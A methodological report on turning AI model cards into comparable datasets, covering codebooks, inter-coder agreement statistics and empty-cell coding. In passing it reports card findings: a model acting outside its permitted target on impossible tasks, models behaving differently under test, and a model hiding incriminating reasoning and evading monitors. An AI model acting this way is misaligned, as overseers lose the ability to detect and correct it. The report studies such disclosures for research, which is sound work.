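# Building comparable cross-company datasets from AI model cards

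## What model cards report and what a dataset built from them can measure

A model card is a public document in which an AI developer describes what one of its models is for, how the developer tested it, how it scored and where it falls short. Some companies title theirs "system card" or "model report", but this report calls them all model cards. A few laws now require some disclosure, but companies mostly choose their own tests, run them under their own conditions and write up the results in their own words. Outside researchers who want to compare developers, or track one developer across several models, first have to turn these documents into a dataset.

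### How the cards grew

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference in January 2019. They envisaged one or two pages under nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (the groups of people and the conditions across which performance may vary), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. Their main worry was discrimination. Commercial face recognition had done badly on darker-skinned women, and researchers had discovered this only after the systems were in use, so they wanted each card to break its results down by group. They wrote two sample cards, one of them for a program that detects smiles in photographs. Among people the program labelled as smiling, it was wrong far more often about older men than about other groups.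 The other card compared two versions of a toxic-comment detector, the earlier of which did poorly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian".

Model cards were meant from the start to help people compare models. But Mitchell and colleagues also thought that cards were unlikely, at least in the near term, to be standardized enough to prevent misleading accounts of a model's results, whether intended or not. That judgement still holds up well eight years later.

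The format spread quickly. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed some 32,000 cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model. The large companies adopted cards too, but the detail in them varies greatly. *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a review by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of Meta, which broke down LLaMA's training data by source (67% from one web collection, 4.5% from the code site GitHub) but for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. NTIA pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell whether such a difference comes from an executive's decision or from the system itself.

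In principle, a model card covers a model, and a system card covers the whole product around it, including its filters, access rules and monitoring. Companies no longer keep to this distinction. For example, the second paragraph of xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) begins "In this model card".

Some model cards are now very long, though for a while in 2025 it looked as if cards might shrink or disappear. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card, though the company had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. The card Google later published was about as detailed as Meta's for Llama 4, according to Fortune, and safety experts criticized both. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5, by contrast, is 319 pages long, according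 to the review *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

### What a card of 2026 contains

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9 for three models named Sol, Terra and Luna, mixes several kinds of evidence, as most long cards do.

Capability tests measure how well a model does useful work, such as answering health questions or solving mathematics problems. Dangerous-capability tests measure how much it could help someone do serious harm, and each developer compares the results with its own thresholds. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical, and treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but below High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic judges in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training synthesize a known chemical or biological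 weapon (level CB-1), but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one (CB-2). xAI sorts its tests into three categories, malicious use, loss of control and dual-use capabilities, and includes a test of harmful manipulation in the third.

Refusal tests give the model forbidden requests and count how often it replies acceptably. Jailbreak tests do the same with prompts designed to get around refusals. OpenAI runs both kinds of test on the model without the product's filters.

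Alignment assessments check whether a model does things nobody asked for, such as deceiving the user, exceeding instructions or acting differently when it recognizes a test. One test gives the model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it acts outside the permitted target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of its September model, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

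The rest of a card covers the safeguards and the decision to release. Anthropic, for instance, offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with filters on biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters, and Anthropic restricts it to vetted people and organizations.

### The Free Systems collection

Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) tried to make this material readable in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, published in the newsletter Free Systems in September. They gathered 22 cards totaling roughly 476,000 words, or almost 32 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. They report that the average system card is about 30,700 words long. The average across all 22 cards is only about 21,600, presumably because the higher figure excludes the documents titled "model card", which must be much shorter.

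They found that the cards do "very different jobs", which was a bigger problem than length. Some consist mainly of capability benchmarks, while others are mostly about safety tests, the model's behaviour or the release decision. Some companies report dozens of quantitative tests, while others report a handful. Even when two companies use the same benchmark, they may run different subsets of its tasks or allow the model different amounts of reasoning.

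Word counts of model cards can mislead as a measure of how much a company discloses. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes the cards as simple, structured overviews, and the company publishes the full results of its frontier safety tests in separate reports. A dataset built only from the cards would therefore understate Google's disclosure.

The collection has since grown to 28 cards from nine companies, listed on Free Systems' *Model Cards* site, where each appears as a trading card with a few headline scores. OpenAI and Anthropic account for 16 of them, so an average over all 28 would mostly describe those two companies. xAI has one card, for Grok 4.6, and the Grok 4.20 card from April is missing.

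### The table a researcher wants

A researcher needs a table with one row per model and one column per question or test. A question that the researcher answers for every model, such as "does the developer state the number of test items?", is an indicator. The written rules for answering it make up the codebook. Each value in the table is a cell, and behind each cell should stand the passage it came from, so that somebody else can check it. Written out one cell per line, part of the row for GPT-5.6 Sol looks like this:

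| Column | Cell | Source passage in OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| Company's own level for cybersecurity | High | Introduction |
| Score on the gore refusal test (higher is better) | 0.708 | Results on challenging prompts |
| Number of test conversations stated beside that score? | No | Results on challenging prompts |
| Score for not overwriting a user's data | 0.83 | Section on accidental data destruction |

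The third line shows why the source passage matters. OpenAI gives gore scores for seven models, and each score matches a fraction of 65 to three decimals. For example, 0.708 is 46/65, and GPT-5.5's 0.800 is 52/65. The test therefore probably has 65 conversations, or a small multiple of that, and the fall from GPT-5.5 to Sol may amount to six conversations, which chance could well explain. The cell should still read "No" because the coder deduced the number of conversations and the company did not disclose it. Deductions belong in a separate column.

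What counts as a row depends on what the dataset is meant to measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as "the same underlying model" with different safeguards. They are one row in a test of what the model knows, but two in a test of what a member of the public can get out of it. The documents also change after publication, so a dataset needs the date of each document and a saved copy. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists addenda and updates next to the cards, and GPT-6.1 Terra appears there as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic issued a list of corrections two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.

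One of those corrections was to Anthropic's statement that Fable 5 did best on a test called Vending-Bench at "max" reasoning effort. It did best at "high", a lower setting. Effort is part of elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, attempts and computing budget that a tester uses to draw out a model's best or typical performance. A score is hard to interpret without details of its elicitation, and OpenAI partly addresses this in its July card by plotting performance across levels of effort.

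Results also depend on the harness, the software that runs a test on a model and scores the answers. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, it also updated its Codex harness, through which the model operates a computer. OpenAI reports that the two together complete tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as GPT-5.6 Sol did. This figure doesn't show how much of the speedup came from the model and how much from the harness.

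The table also has to record who did the testing. First-party results come from the model's developer, and third-party results come from someone independent of it. The results in SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) are third-party. OpenAI gave SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, early access and suggested ways of eliciting the model's full capability, but SecureBio kept control of the method. Third-party results can also appear in a developer's own card, so coders can't classify results by where they were published. For example, Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 contains a report by the independent evaluator METR (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

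### Disclosure, score and safety

A dataset built from model cards could measure what companies disclose, how their models score, or how safe the models are. People easily confuse these measures, and one can rise while another falls.

A dataset built from model cards can measure disclosure most easily, because the cards themselves are the evidence. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, for example, rates companies on what they make public. A test score in a model card is the result of one test under one set of conditions. Safety is how likely the model is to contribute to harm, given its actual users and safeguards. Model cards don't report that likelihood, so researchers have to infer it.

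OpenAI's two cards from the summer of 2026 show that a company can disclose more about a property while its results on that property get worse. Both cards cover monitorability, which is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the model's written reasoning. In the July card, the company's own monitorability tests take up about eight pages. Two months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a 28-page chapter on monitorability, including an outside evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Page counts are a crude measure, but by any reasonable codebook OpenAI disclosed more in the second card. It also reported a decline. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its reasoning, and can sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers ask it to.

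In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, and OpenAI calls Astra the better aligned of the two. That may well be right, but if the flagging relied on the model's written reasoning, which has become less revealing, part of the drop could be due to misbehaviour that went undetected.

SecureBio found an even wider gap between score and safety within a single model. In one test, it asked an agent to get around the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without any biological safeguards refused none of these requests. An early version with only the external filters switched off refused 2.1%, and after SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all. Every version with the full production safeguards also refused them all. These are all correct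 refusal rates for "GPT-6.2 Astra", but only the production figure describes what an ordinary user would encounter. SecureBio also reports a score of about 61% on a virology test, far above the median expert, but that score excludes refused questions. It therefore measures the model's knowledge and gives little indication of how much of that knowledge a user could obtain.

A company's safety assessment can also change without any of its scores changing. Anthropic now rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

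### Four obstacles

Model cards are largely prose, which someone has to convert into values. For example, OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 Sol "remains strong" at not overwriting a user's data, and reports a score of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5. One careful coder might record this as "worse" and another as "about the same".

Many cells will also be empty. OpenAI's July card includes a forecast of how often the new model will break content rules in real use. OpenAI states that it made this forecast only for Sol, so readers know why the cells for Terra and Luna are blank. In other cases, a reader often cannot tell whether a company skipped a test or ran it and did not publish the result.

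Even when two cells both contain numbers, the numbers may not measure the same thing. OpenAI warns that the refusal scores in its July table are not directly comparable with scores outside it, because policies, graders and datasets have changed. If OpenAI's scores are not directly comparable with its own earlier ones, there is little reason to expect them to be comparable with xAI's.

Finally, both the tests and the companies change over time. Thinking Machines enters the Free Systems collection in July 2026, so industry averages from before that month cover a different set of companies. OpenAI built its current refusal test because its models were scoring close to the maximum on the old one. In the July card, it also merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the underlying test. A program that matched columns by name would record that the "violence"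 test had ended and a new "gore" test had begun.

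## Turning prose into codes that two readers agree on

Two people who read the same model cards independently should arrive at mostly the same values. The cards' headings are little help because they vary so much. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) counted 947 different section names across 100 model cards on Hugging Face and the documentation of five frontier models. Information on how to use a model appeared under 97 labels, and licence terms appeared under eight. Coders therefore have to search for content, and the codebook has to define that content closely enough for two people to recognize it.

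### Building the codebook

A codebook starts with the unit, the thing that one code describes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scores whole companies, each through its flagship model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) rates every chemical and biological benchmark in a card separately. This finer unit fits the material better, because a developer may state the number of questions for one test and omit it for the next, and a single code for the whole card would hide the difference. It also multiplies the work, since a long card can contain dozens of tests.

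*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) examines what documents disclose about contamination, which happens when answers reach a model through its training data or during the test itself. The study coded only one test per document. Coders had to take the first capability score in the body text, even if the document described a later test better. Despite this rule, the two coders picked the same benchmark in only 25 of 35 documents.

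Each indicator then needs a definition of what counts as evidence. Wan and colleagues give every indicator a name, a short question, notes on what would satisfy it and an example disclosure that does. "Does the developer describe the model's capabilities?" would be a poor indicator because almost any card passes. Under their definition of the capabilities indicator, a company earns the point only if it lists the capabilities it specifically optimized for in post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves.

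Some codebooks allow only yes or no. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided eight promises that companies had made from 2023 onwards into 30 yes/no indicators. They expected narrow questions to leave less room for subjective judgement, and they point out that anyone can later combine many small codes into a finer scale. But yes/no codes lose detail. If the indicator is "does the card report statistical uncertainty properly?", a card that does half of what the coder wants must still be coded yes or no.

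Graded levels keep that detail, provided the codebook defines where each level begins. The best worked-out example is a proposed reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which has 28 criteria for chemical and biological tests. Each criterion has a "minimum" and a list of what earns "full credit", and a card gets 1 point for full credit, 0.5 for the minimum alone and 0 otherwise. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a measure such as a confidence interval with its confidence level, and full credit also requires the number of runs. A card that gives a 95% interval but no number of runs therefore gets half a point. Items from the full-credit list can't make up for a missing minimum, so two coders who follow the rule will both give zero to a card that reports the number of runs but no interval.

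Most disputes come from borderline passages, so the codebook should settle as many as possible in advance. In the contamination study, a reference to "standard settings" without a source counts as a partial disclosure of elicitation. So does a training cutoff date that the document never relates to the dates of the test questions. A coder may record "absent" only after searching the document for a fixed list of terms, and must cite a page for every other disclosure code.

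A codebook needs a pilot because nobody thinks of all such cases beforehand. Angulo and colleagues had their coders try nine documents and discuss where they differed, then amended five rules before the main round. They left the pilot documents out of their agreement figures because the coders had already discussed them. They also planned to recode those nine documents under the amended rules, but ran out of time and money.

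In the main round, both people code every cell without seeing each other's answers. The team calculates agreement before anybody discusses the disagreements, because agreement after discussion is close to 100% by construction. Then someone has to settle the disputed cells. Wan and colleagues had the scorers talk until they agreed. Reed and colleagues brought all three authors together, and they voted on a few difficult cases. Angulo and colleagues gave 98 disputed cells, in random order, to a team member who had coded nothing. They also published the results, which show that the adjudicator was slightly generous. Where both codes were on the scale, 50 decisions went to the higher code, 37 to the lower and one in between.

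Wan and colleagues also sent their draft codes to the companies, as did Reed and colleagues. This catches mistakes, but it is one-sided, because companies have reason to report disclosures the coders missed but not points they didn't deserve. In the Transparency Index, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators each. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points out of 100, and AI21 Labs gained 19. Anyone studying the documents as published should keep the codes from before the review as well as the final ones.

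### What hand coding found in 2025

The 2025 Transparency Index covers 13 companies on 100 yes/no indicators, or 1,300 cells. Seven companies wrote their own reports on the indicators. For the other six, including Anthropic and xAI, the Index team searched public documents and also had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, search the same kinds of sources.

The agent was useful for searching. On average, it found material that the people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that they had found on eight. It did best on policies and product use, where the evidence is scattered over many pages. It did worse on training data and computing power, probably because those questions require a close reading of a few long documents. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't. Recognizing them often took expertise, so the team checked everything by hand.

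The average score was 40.69. IBM got 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three reported how well their safeguards work. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlaps with the tests it reports, which makes any capability score hard to interpret.

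The best-known developers scored in the middle. Anthropic received every point that OpenAI did except those for a bug bounty for AI flaws and a policy on keeping and deleting data, and it received some that OpenAI didn't. According to Stanford CRFM's project website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the five companies that release their models' weights outscored the eight that don't, on average, in every domain. But much of that lead comes from IBM and AI21 Labs. The other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, are all in the lower half.

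Reed and colleagues, two of them at the research organization GovAI, studied far fewer documents in far more depth, applying STREAM to three cards from spring 2025: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts separately noted the relevant passages, rated each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied, and wrote a short rationale. Only one analyst did the first reading of the Gemini card. Reed and colleagues then settled the ratings together and invited the companies' safety teams to object.

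The paper describes STREAM as having 28 criteria but reports its results out of 23, probably because some of the criteria are alternatives. Three apply only when people grade the answers, and another three only when a model does. Three apply when the developer compares the model with human test-takers, and two when it doesn't. At most three criteria from each pair of alternatives can apply, which leaves 23. This also explains the smaller totals for individual tests. A multiple-choice test needs no grader, which leaves 20 criteria, or 19 if there is no human comparison either.

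Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one of the three cards, and eight of those were met fully by at least one. The write-up of any single test met far fewer. OpenAI's write-up of a test on laboratory protocols met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly, and its write-up of a test on long-form biorisk questions met 8 of 22. The best-documented test in Anthropic's card met 11 of 23, and the best-documented test in Google's met 5 of 19. No card met the remaining seven criteria, even partly. No card gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have led the company to a different conclusion about risk.

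The developers could learn from one another. All three used a version of the same virology test, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and it left out the human experts' scores that the other two included. Three cards are too few to rank companies, and these three were among the most detailed available. Reed and colleagues don't report how often the two analysts agreed, so readers have to take the ratings partly on trust or check the published rationales one by one.

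### Agreement beyond chance

Wan and colleagues report that their scorers agreed on 89.4% of the cells. Wang and colleagues report 75.6% agreement across 480 cells and call this substantial. Percentages like these are hard to judge because two coders who tick boxes at random will also agree some of the time. If both tick "yes" for almost every cell, they will agree on nearly all of them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It divides the agreement that coders achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

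κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the chance agreement for a yes/no indicator, multiply the two coders' shares of "yes", multiply their shares of "no", and add the two products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two coders check 100 cards for the number of test items, and compare two possible outcomes:

| | Some shared "no" codes | No shared "no" codes |
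|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 80 | 90 |
| Both say no | 10 | 0 |
| Only one says yes | 5 + 5 | 5 + 5 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Each coder's share of "yes" | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Chance agreement | 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745 | 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 |
| Kappa | 0.155 / 0.255 = 0.61 | −0.005 / 0.095 = −0.05 |

The coders agree on 90 cards in both cases, but kappa falls from 0.61 to slightly below zero. When they share no "no" codes, each coder answers "no" for five cards, and the other answers "yes" for all five. Nothing in the data suggests that they can recognize a card that omits the number of items. If two people each marked 95 of the 100 cards "yes" at random, they would agree on about 90.5 cards on average, slightly more than these coders did.

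Kappa also becomes unstable when one answer dominates. If the coders had agreed on one of those ten disputed cards, both calling it a "no", kappa would have risen from −0.05 to 0.13. Model cards produce many such lopsided indicators. In the Transparency Index, every company got the points for a change log and terms of use, and none got the point for overlap between training data and tests.

The published percentages allow a rough estimate of kappa. Companies in the White House study earned 53% of the points. If both coders awarded points at about that rate, chance agreement was 0.50 and kappa was about 0.51. This is "moderate" agreement on the scale Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, which many researchers still use, and "substantial" agreement starts above 0.6. Scores in the Transparency Index averaged about 31 out of 100 before the companies' review, so the same calculation gives a chance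 agreement of 0.57 and a kappa of about 0.75, which is good for this kind of work.

Both estimates may also overstate agreement because they pool all indicators, which can raise kappa without any improvement in the coding. In Angulo and colleagues' study, two coders reached kappas between 0.00 and 0.35 on the eight separate variables, but 0.46 on all of them together. Observed agreement, with partial credit for near misses, was 0.759 by either method. Pooling raised kappa by lowering the agreement expected by chance from 0.693 to 0.554, because it mixed variables on which "absent" is almost universal with others on which it isn't. A dataset should therefore come with agreement figures for each indicator.

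Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure, equal to 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It also comes out at 0.61 and −0.05 in the two examples above, so switching to alpha doesn't solve the problem of lopsided indicators. But alpha is more flexible than the basic form of Cohen's kappa, which requires two coders who have both coded everything and counts every disagreement equally. Alpha can handle any number of coders, cells that some of them skipped, and graded scales on which "satisfied" against "not satisfied" is a worse split than "satisfied" against "partially satisfied". For two coders with a graded scale and no gaps, a weighted version of kappa also works. Krippendorff advises relying on data only when alpha is at least 0.8, and drawing only tentative conclusions when it is between about 0.67 and 0.8.

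For lopsided indicators, some researchers add a measure by the statistician Kilem Gwet that doesn't drop sharply just because one answer dominates. It gives 0.87 and 0.89 for the two examples. In the contamination study, coders checked whether each document considered that a test's source material might be in the training data. Kappa was 0.00 and Gwet's measure was 0.89, because hardly any document mentioned the subject and the coders mostly agreed that it wasn't there. But as Angulo and colleagues say, this leaves the coding of such indicators untested, because there were too few positive cases to show whether coders would recognize one. A better remedy is to add documents to the pilot that are known to contain the rare disclosure.

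### When a question does not apply

The contamination study is the strictest test so far of a codebook for these documents, because its two coders had not helped design the codebook and worked from the manual alone. The Transparency Index's scorers belonged to the team that runs it and presumably shared much unwritten understanding, which may explain part of the gap between the two projects' results. Angulo and colleagues coded 12 system cards, 20 benchmark papers and nine third-party reports. They scored full disclosure 2, partial disclosure 1 and no disclosure 0, with a separate code for "not applicable".

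On most variables, the coders mainly had trouble deciding how much detail was enough. For example, both would see that a document mentioned its harness but disagree on whether the mention identified it. Angulo and colleagues conclude that most disagreement was between partial and full disclosure, since merging those two codes raises kappa to 0.56, while merging "none" with "partial" raises it only to 0.49. Raw agreement suggests the opposite. It rises from 65% to 73% when partial and full are merged, and to 78% when none and partial are. The coders must therefore have split more often over whether a document disclosed anything at all (roughly 30 of 232 cells) than over whether disclosure was partial or full (about 19). This is another example of how kappa can mislead when some codes are rare.

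The most instructive dispute concerned contamination during the test, such as when a model with internet access looks up the answers. The question doesn't apply to a model with no tools and nothing to search, so the manual told coders to record "not applicable" for those models. One coder asked whether only internet access counted. The team sent both coders an identically worded reply saying that any source outside the model's weights counted, including files and search indexes.

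Both coders changed their practice after that, but they still didn't converge. Of the 18 remaining disagreements on this variable, ten were about whether it applied. One coder marked it "not applicable" for several agents that plainly had a file system to search, while the other didn't for a test that allowed no tools. The adjudicator decided the variable applied in all ten cases. Angulo and colleagues have since replaced the explanation with a step-by-step procedure in which coders ask whether the test had a persistent environment, then whether it had a network connection, and so on. They haven't tested it yet, but the approach is sensible. Datasets should record whether an indicator applies in its own column, which coders should fill in before they look for the disclosure.

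Giving companies credit for commitments that don't apply to them can distort a study's results. Wang and colleagues awarded points for watermarking audio and images to companies that make no audio or image models, because those companies had nothing to watermark. The average score on that commitment was 92.2%, the highest of the eight. Among the companies that do make such models, it was 83.9%.

The system cards were the easiest documents to code. The coders agreed on 75% of their cells, compared with about 60% for the other documents, partly because the cards contained so little to find. None of the 12 cards fully disclosed any of the eight items for the test that the coders examined, although all 12 included some information about elicitation. Cards that cover dozens of tests have little room for the details of each, and the coders examined only the first test, which in some cards may have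 been documented less fully than others.

### Language models as coders

Double coding by hand is slow, and Mamirov and colleagues replaced it entirely with an automated process. For each model and each subject in their framework, a program writes search queries and retrieves passages from cards, technical reports, blog posts and code repositories. Three language models then separately label the documentation as "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label is used. Coding 50 models cost less than $3. The paper's text gives the number of subjects as 23, while its table lists 36, but by either count, coding one subject for one model cost less than a third of a cent.

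The results look plausible. The gaps were largest on deception, which is worth four points per model, and the 50 models lost 148 of the 200 points available. But Mamirov and colleagues rely on agreement among the three models as evidence that the codes are correct, and they report no comparison with human coders.

Agreement among language models is weak evidence that their labels are valid, because models that make the same errors also agree. Suppose three models each label 80% of cells correctly, and each label is simply right or wrong. If their errors are independent, the majority is right in about 90% of cells (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). If they all make the same errors, they agree on every cell, but the majority is right in only 80%, the same as a single model.

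There are good reasons to expect the three models in the Atlas to share errors. They all read the same retrieved passages, so if the search misses the relevant page, all three will code the item as absent. Language models also learn from similar data. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that, on one set of benchmark results, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Newer models surely make fewer mistakes than those of 2025, but that doesn't make their remaining mistakes independent.

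Human coders can share errors too, especially if they wrote the codebook together, so they differ from programs only in degree. For both, the solution is to compare the codes with a sample that somebody has carefully checked against the full documents. If the program agrees with 180 of 200 checked cells, its accuracy is probably between 85% and 93%. The sample should contain plenty of the rare codes, because otherwise a program that always answers "absent" will score well. Machine coding is cheap enough that cost is no reason to skip this check.

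The Transparency Index's division of labour, in which an agent searched and people judged, seems right for now. It exposed both the agent's false finds and the people's oversights. In the contamination study, the coders did not see any machine-suggested codes, so they could not simply approve them. A further precaution would be to use models from several developers, or at least not to have a company's own model rate its documents. The Index's agent ran on Claude, and Anthropic was one of the six companies it searched. There is no sign that this affected the result, and people reviewed what the agent found.

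### Grades from an expert panel

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) uses experts' letter grades instead of coding each indicator with a detailed codebook. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators and sent it to seven experts. Each expert graded the companies in the domains they knew best, out of six, and decided how much each indicator should count. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

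Experts can consider facts that a checklist leaves out. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. Their rule was to credit any constructive step, so a coder following it had to award the point, whereas an expert could weigh the partnerships against the encryption. The expert panel marked companies down for weakening earlier promises to pause development, which an indicator such as "has a published safety framework" would not capture.

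The drawback is that outsiders can't tell what a grade consists of. Without fixed weights, there is no way to tell whether two experts disagree because they read the evidence differently or because they care about different things. Outsiders also can't calculate how far the experts agreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Alpha would be useful here because it can handle several raters who each grade only some of the domains on an ordered scale. The institute could publish an alpha for each domain without revealing who gave which grade.

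Small differences in grading can change a company's letter grade. OpenAI averaged 2.28 and got a C, below the 2.3 needed for the C+ it had in the previous edition. It would have kept the C+ if around three experts had graded it one notch higher in a single domain.

The evidence also combines what companies disclose, how their models score on outside safety benchmarks, and how the companies behave, for example towards whistleblowers and the military. All of this is relevant to the institute's question of how responsibly companies act. But a researcher who wants to measure only disclosure can't use the overall grade, and would have to go back to the evidence sheets, which the institute publishes.

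### How xAI scored both 80% and 14

In December 2025, two projects rated xAI's transparency and reached opposite conclusions. xAI scored about 80% in the Atlas, level with Anthropic and among the best, but 14 out of 100 in the Transparency Index, where it tied for last place. Anthropic scored 46 in the Index, more than three times as much as xAI. A difference in leniency would not by itself explain these results, because the companies would still rank in a similar order.

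ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance conduct, have the same problem. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six rating agencies and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their ratings. Agencies' use of different indicators for the same subject (measurement) accounted for 56% of the divergence, their inclusion of different subjects (scope) for 38%, and the different importance they gave to subjects (weights) for only 6%. The paper also found that an agency with a good overall opinion of a company tends to score it well on individual subjects, a habit that an expert panel could easily share.

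Scores for AI companies may also differ because the companies release several models a year and raters can pick different ones. Wan and colleagues scored Grok 3, xAI's flagship in May 2025. They found nothing that earned a point under risks or under mitigations in the model itself, although xAI got 40% for downstream mitigations, such as those in products. Mamirov and colleagues designed their framework using, among other sources, xAI's November card for Grok 4.1, which deals mostly with refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks. They give the 80% for xAI as a provider and don't list the models behind it. If the Atlas score is based mainly on newer models, the two teams read different documents.

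The Transparency Index and the Atlas also differ greatly in scope. In the Index, 34 of the 100 indicators concern the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model, and 36 concern what happens after release, including the number of users, government contracts and protection for whistleblowers. xAI disclosed very little of this. The Atlas has 20 points for training data, hardware, software and energy use, and no subject for whistleblowers or government contracts. But a card that describes its tests for jailbreaks, sycophancy, hallucinations and deception in detail can get 14 points in the Atlas. In the Index, the same four tests would mainly help with the risk evaluation indicator, which is worth one point.

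Even where both projects cover a subject, they measure it differently. The Index gives a company the point for risk evaluation only if it tests for risks before release and publishes the results at the same time as the model, so a thorough card that appears six weeks later gets no point. In the Atlas, the language models rate how substantive the documentation is, and the same late card could well count as "detailed".

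The weights can't explain the gap by themselves, even though the Atlas gives 45% of its points to critical risks and safety evaluation. Wan and colleagues publish each company's percentage in 15 major dimensions, and xAI's highest is 75%, for its policy on model behaviour. A weighted average can't exceed its highest component, so no weighting of these dimensions would bring xAI to 80%. Moving weight towards risks, as the Atlas does, would lower xAI's score, since it has 0% in that dimension. Most of the gap must therefore come from the choice of model, the scope and the measurement, and the ESG research gives reason to suspect measurement in particular.

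To find out how much the model and the method each contribute to the difference in scores, someone could score Grok 4.1 with the Index's codebook and run Grok 3 through the Atlas program. They could then separate the two effects by comparing both models under one method and both methods on one model. Publishing the code for every cell, as the Index does, makes such comparisons much easier and lets readers apply their own weights. Researchers shouldn't combine the published totals. Averaging 80 and 14 gives 47, which would make xAI look slightly more transparent than Anthropic does in the Index, and neither project found that.

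## What an empty cell means and how to analyse it

Two coders can agree that a cell is empty without knowing why. If the column records jailbreak success (the share of attempts that get a forbidden answer from a model), the developer may never have run such a test, may have run one but not published the result, or may have published it in a document that neither coder opened. Treating all these blanks alike will make some companies look safer, or more secretive, than they are.

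### Reasons for an empty cell

A codebook should give each reason its own code and list the evidence that would justify it:

| Code | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Not run | The developer says so, or the test did not exist when the model came out |
| Run but not reported | The card mentions the test without a result, or a result turns up later from another source |
| Withheld | A redaction notice, or a statement from an outsider who read the full version |
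| Not applicable | The model lacks the feature that the test examines |
| Reported elsewhere | A link in the card, or a search of the company's other documents |
| Missed by the coder | A second coding, or a search of the full text |
| Unknown | None of the above |

"Not run" and "run but not reported" are the hardest to tell apart. Sometimes the developer says which applies, as OpenAI did when it stated that it made its July forecast only for GPT-5.6 Sol. Later cards can also help, because developers often compare a new model with older ones and may include results missing from the older models' own cards. But the developer may have run the test on the old model only when it wrote the new card, so the coder should record the value's source and date. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for better reporting, lists questions that directly address this problem, including whether anyone ran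 the evaluation on earlier versions of the model without reporting it, and whether there are legal, procedural or strategic limits on publication.

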